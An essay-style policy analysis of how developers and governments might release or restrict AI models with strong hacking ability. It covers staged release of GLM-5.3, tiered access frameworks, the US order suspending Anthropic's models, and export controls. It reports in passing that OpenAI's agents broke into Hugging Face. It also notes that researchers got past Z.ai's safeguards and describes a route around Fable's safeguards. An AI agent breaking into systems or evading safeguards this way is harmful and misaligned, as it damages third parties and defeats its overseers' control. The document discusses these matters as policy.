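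The Hugging Face attack shows how a warning might have helped. If OpenAI had announced at the end of May that its agents had reached the internet, the warning could only have been general, but Hugging Face would have had nearly six weeks to look for exposed login credentials and replace them before the agents found some that worked.

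## What lies between full release and secrecy?

OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face in May without publishing its model or even describing it in detail. A developer decides separately what to say about a model, who may use it and who gets the weights, so there are several options between secrecy and full release.

### Six options

| Option | Who can use the model | Who can observe its use | What the developer can undo |
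|---|---|---|---|
| Announce and withhold | The developer's staff | The developer | Everything except the news that such a model is possible |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations | The developer | It can change the model or revoke access |
| Hosted access with guardrails | Anyone who can open an account | The developer | It can change the model, tighten the guardrails or ban users |
| Delayed release of weights | Chosen testers, then everyone | The developer, until publication | Everything until publication, then nothing |
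| Release after passing tests | Testers, then everyone if the model passes | The developer and testers, until publication | Everything until publication, then nothing |
| Full release at once | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only whoever runs each copy | Nothing |

How well each option works depends partly on who else has a similar model. If a rival secretly has one, announcing a withheld model warns defenders but doesn't give them a tool for finding vulnerabilities in their own systems. Vetted access gives them that tool, provided the right defenders are on the list. Hosted access reaches many more people, though its guardrails may block security work that defenders need to do. Publishing the weights lets every defender with suitable hardware run the model, but also makes it available to attackers who could not have built one themselves.

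If a rival has already published an equivalent model, a developer that withholds or further delays its own keeps very little from attackers, and the model will easily pass a test that measures only added risk. Hosted access is still useful, because it serves people without the hardware to run a large model, and the developer can catch criminals careless enough to use it.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until the evening of 28 August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai then widened access and opened its API, and published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete. According to Axios, Z.ai had acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified and used the model once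 the weights were public.

The licence lets anyone run the model, fine-tune it and use it commercially, according to the Chinese news report *GLM-5.3*. An organisation must pass a security review only if its annual revenue exceeds $10 billion and it wants to offer the model to outside customers. This requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which already have reputations to protect, but not a small firm selling access to a copy that doesn't refuse requests.

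Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back those of the larger one. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that people had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking ability, delaying the larger model's release gave less protection than it seemed to.

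Two weeks is long enough to run more tests but not to repair much software. Under the baseline assumptions of Commey's model, a two-week head start would protect defenders only about 9% of the time. Z.ai also used the delay to strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers still got past them in most attempts.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, criticised the plan on 17 August, before the weights were released. Linking to Z.ai's launch page, he warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning isn't wrong just because OpenAI sells competing closed models, or because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face five weeks earlier. DeepLearning.AI suggests the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's weak ExploitBench results in July, but GLM-5.3 did much better on that test.

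Brockman said in July that putting strong models "in defenders' hands is very important" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic do this by requiring organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, with no end date, whereas Z.ai's restrictions lasted two weeks. Registration keeps a developer in control for longer, but it doesn't help defenders who haven't registered before an emergency, as Hugging Face hadn't in July.

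### Matching the release to the risk

In *Beyond the Binary*, which they completed in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show to be safe. Their proposal has four tiers:

- Anyone can download the model. This would remain the norm for most models.
- Only researchers with checked credentials can download it. This suits a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value.
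- Researchers can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they never handle the weights.
- Nobody outside the developer gets the model, because no form of access is safe enough.

The second tier is modelled on medical research, where collections such as UK Biobank give sensitive data only to approved scientists. But a single leak makes a model's weights permanently public. Meta tried restricted downloads with its first Llama model in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. If each approved laboratory had a 1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 18% with 20 laboratories and 87% with 200. A sandbox avoids most of this risk, but it costs money to run, and whoever runs it decides which experiments to allow.

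The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 gives developers a fuller method. They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth how much is tolerable. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Decision |
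|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights. The risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or hosting the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

Tse and colleagues set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company can judge a model it hosts with safeguards in place, but if it publishes the weights, it has to consider the most that a well-equipped group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.

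Under the framework, developers make an overall judgement instead of testing each factor separately, and Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They ask for the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, when an open model would exceed the best closed ones, and for lighter checks when it is well behind. Because small risks add up over many releases, they also want developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change.

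GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release, so Z.ai is partly assessing its own decision. Restrictions in the yellow zone make a dangerous model tolerable only while they last, and on 28 August GLM-5.3 could still do everything it could do two weeks earlier. Under the framework, publishing it made sense only if the evaluations had shown it to be less dangerous than Z.ai feared, or if society had become better protected in the meantime. A developer could tie the end of a delay to better protection, for example by waiting until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws that its model had found. At the pace of repairs under Project Glasswing, that might take years.

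If a developer publishes a model and then discovers that it belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on other people. Tse and colleagues look mainly to the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them, which can check users' identities and watch for misuse. They warn that the conditions attached to a model often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy.

### The American order of June 2026

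A government can also change who has access to a model after its release. The order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that recalling models for such a narrow weakness would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to say this, but any model that is good at repairing code will have this weakness to some degree, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both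 start with finding it.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts as an export, because the user never sees the weights. The government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but its earlier guidance held that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds. According to Tech Policy Press, the rules assume that an item moves between countries, but only access to a hosted model's abilities crosses the border.

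Giving someone a model's weights would probably count as a release of technology. But the same rules exempt software that is already widely available, arguably including weights that anyone can download. The law may therefore be easiest to apply just before a developer publishes the weights.

The government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

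The order had wider effects. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable returned, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners before releasing it publicly on 9 July. Some European lawmakers called America's power over these models a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI.

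On 16 June, four days after the shutdown, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. It was weaker than Fable 5, but the American order did not apply to it, and it would help users build attacks that Anthropic's safeguards were meant to block. If an order removes a guarded model but leaves a less guarded one available, some users may switch.

### Banning Chinese open-weight models

In July American officials turned their attention to Chinese developers, mainly because they believed Moonshot had distilled American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations, were "on the table". According to Lawfare, the industry letter defending open weights had grown from 25 signatories to more than 230, not counting Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

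Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes an outright ban even though he expects open models to make dangerous hacking easier. American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and do useful security work. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems, GLM-5.2 helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. A ban would take such models away from law-abiding companies, while criminals could keep their copies. Putting a developer on the Entity List doesn't stop it from publishing models. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, has been on the list since January 2025.

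Restricting American open models would have other drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down their development would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models, since most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model. A second points out that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. These arguments are strongest against rules that cover every open model, because a rule for only the few with exceptional hacking or biological abilities would leave most users unaffected.

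### Compulsory testing

Dario Amodei supports compulsory safety testing for all capable models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. Anthropic's statement in June also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly opposes exempting open models from rules on reducing risk, though it calls banning them a terrible idea.

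Testing can prevent a dangerous open release only if it happens before the weights are published. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became public. That was too late to prevent the release, though the results could still be used to warn people about the model. The timing suggests that a compulsory wait of about a month would be long enough for a useful assessment. The United States already has a voluntary arrangement under which developers can offer the government a model for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners.

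Without common standards, one developer's caution has little effect on another's release. Özcan and colleagues compare two models released in May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek released an open-weight update to R1 with few restrictions. By July, the R1 update scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help build a weapon, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but nobody had required DeepSeek to test for this.

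A national law would reach only some developers. Congress could require Amazon to submit Ergo for testing before publishing it, but it couldn't require the same of Z.ai, which is based in Beijing. It could forbid American companies to host an untested model, which would make the model harder to find and use but wouldn't remove it from the internet. Özcan and colleagues therefore want the national AI safety institutes to agree on common tests, though they acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities.

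### Rules in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed models from some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. In that case, under the Act's code of practice, they must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain their cybersecurity. Because developers can't easily monitor weights after publishing them, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will use the model.

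The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but this threshold is a poor measure of hacking ability. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of training tokens. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters at a time, so by this estimate it would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. A developer could stay below the threshold and still produce a model that is very good at attacking software. The European Commission would then have to designate that model individually as posing systemic risk.

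The Act also treats people who alter a model as its legal provider if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule may influence a company that builds a product on an open model, but someone who removes the model's refusals and uploads the result under a false name is unlikely to comply.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that differ sharply from the American order of June, which cut off foreigners' use of a hosted model. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the Chinese draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, app or API. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A developer like Z.ai might therefore need permission to publish a new model that contains restricted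 technology, which would let officials stop a release before it became permanent.

Uren had predicted something like this in July, when he doubted that China's government would stay comfortable for long with its companies publishing models that anyone could use for hacking. But the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

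### The worry about concentrated power

Any restriction on access requires someone to decide who gets it. If a few companies and governments make that decision for the best models, they gain an advantage over everyone else and can withdraw access for reasons unrelated to safety. The June order gave foreign users of American models good reason to worry about this. Özcan and colleagues concede that a strict tiered system may one day leave most of the world without the most capable models, though they think this could still be the safest option.

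Early in 2026, Dean Ball called open models an "insurance policy" against government control. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI and was arguing that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. He thought a world dominated by open models would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Ball's two positions are compatible if open models are valuable as a fallback but can't fund the whole industry.

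Publishing weights also spreads power less evenly than it may seem. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so most people will use it through a company that runs it. But many companies in many countries can do so, and no single company can cut everyone off, which is a real gain over depending on Anthropic or OpenAI.

Supporters of restricted access can answer much of the objection by restricting less. Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open. An independent body could approve users under published criteria and hear appeals, so that a small hospital in Kenya would not depend on an American company's sales team for access. Restrictions could also expire unless the developer gave new evidence of danger. Publication is permanent, whereas a delay of several months concentrates power only until the weights are released. The objection is much stronger against restrictions with no end date,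 because the companies that profit from them would also judge whether they were still necessary.

### What reaches a covert builder

Most of these measures affect developers that want customers or publicity. A state that hides its model wants neither.

| Measure | Company hosting a model | Company publishing weights | Covert builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order restricting access to a hosted model | Yes | No | No |
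| Ban on using certain open-weight models | No | Partly: lawful users stop, but copies remain | No |
| Compulsory tests before release | Yes | Yes, if the company is within the law's reach | No, since there is no release |
| Licences for exporting weights | Only if it sends weights abroad | Yes, before publication | Only by denying it a published model to start from |
| Controls on advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large training runs |
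| Inspections and chip tracking | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the programme is large enough to detect |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers lose control of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. One such point is the supply of chips to a secret frontier programme, although smuggling weakens the controls.

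Chip controls and inspections would do little to stop a small team from retraining a published model, but rules about publication can keep the team from getting a strong model to start from. Once a strong model is public, later restrictions would only keep the team from getting a better one.
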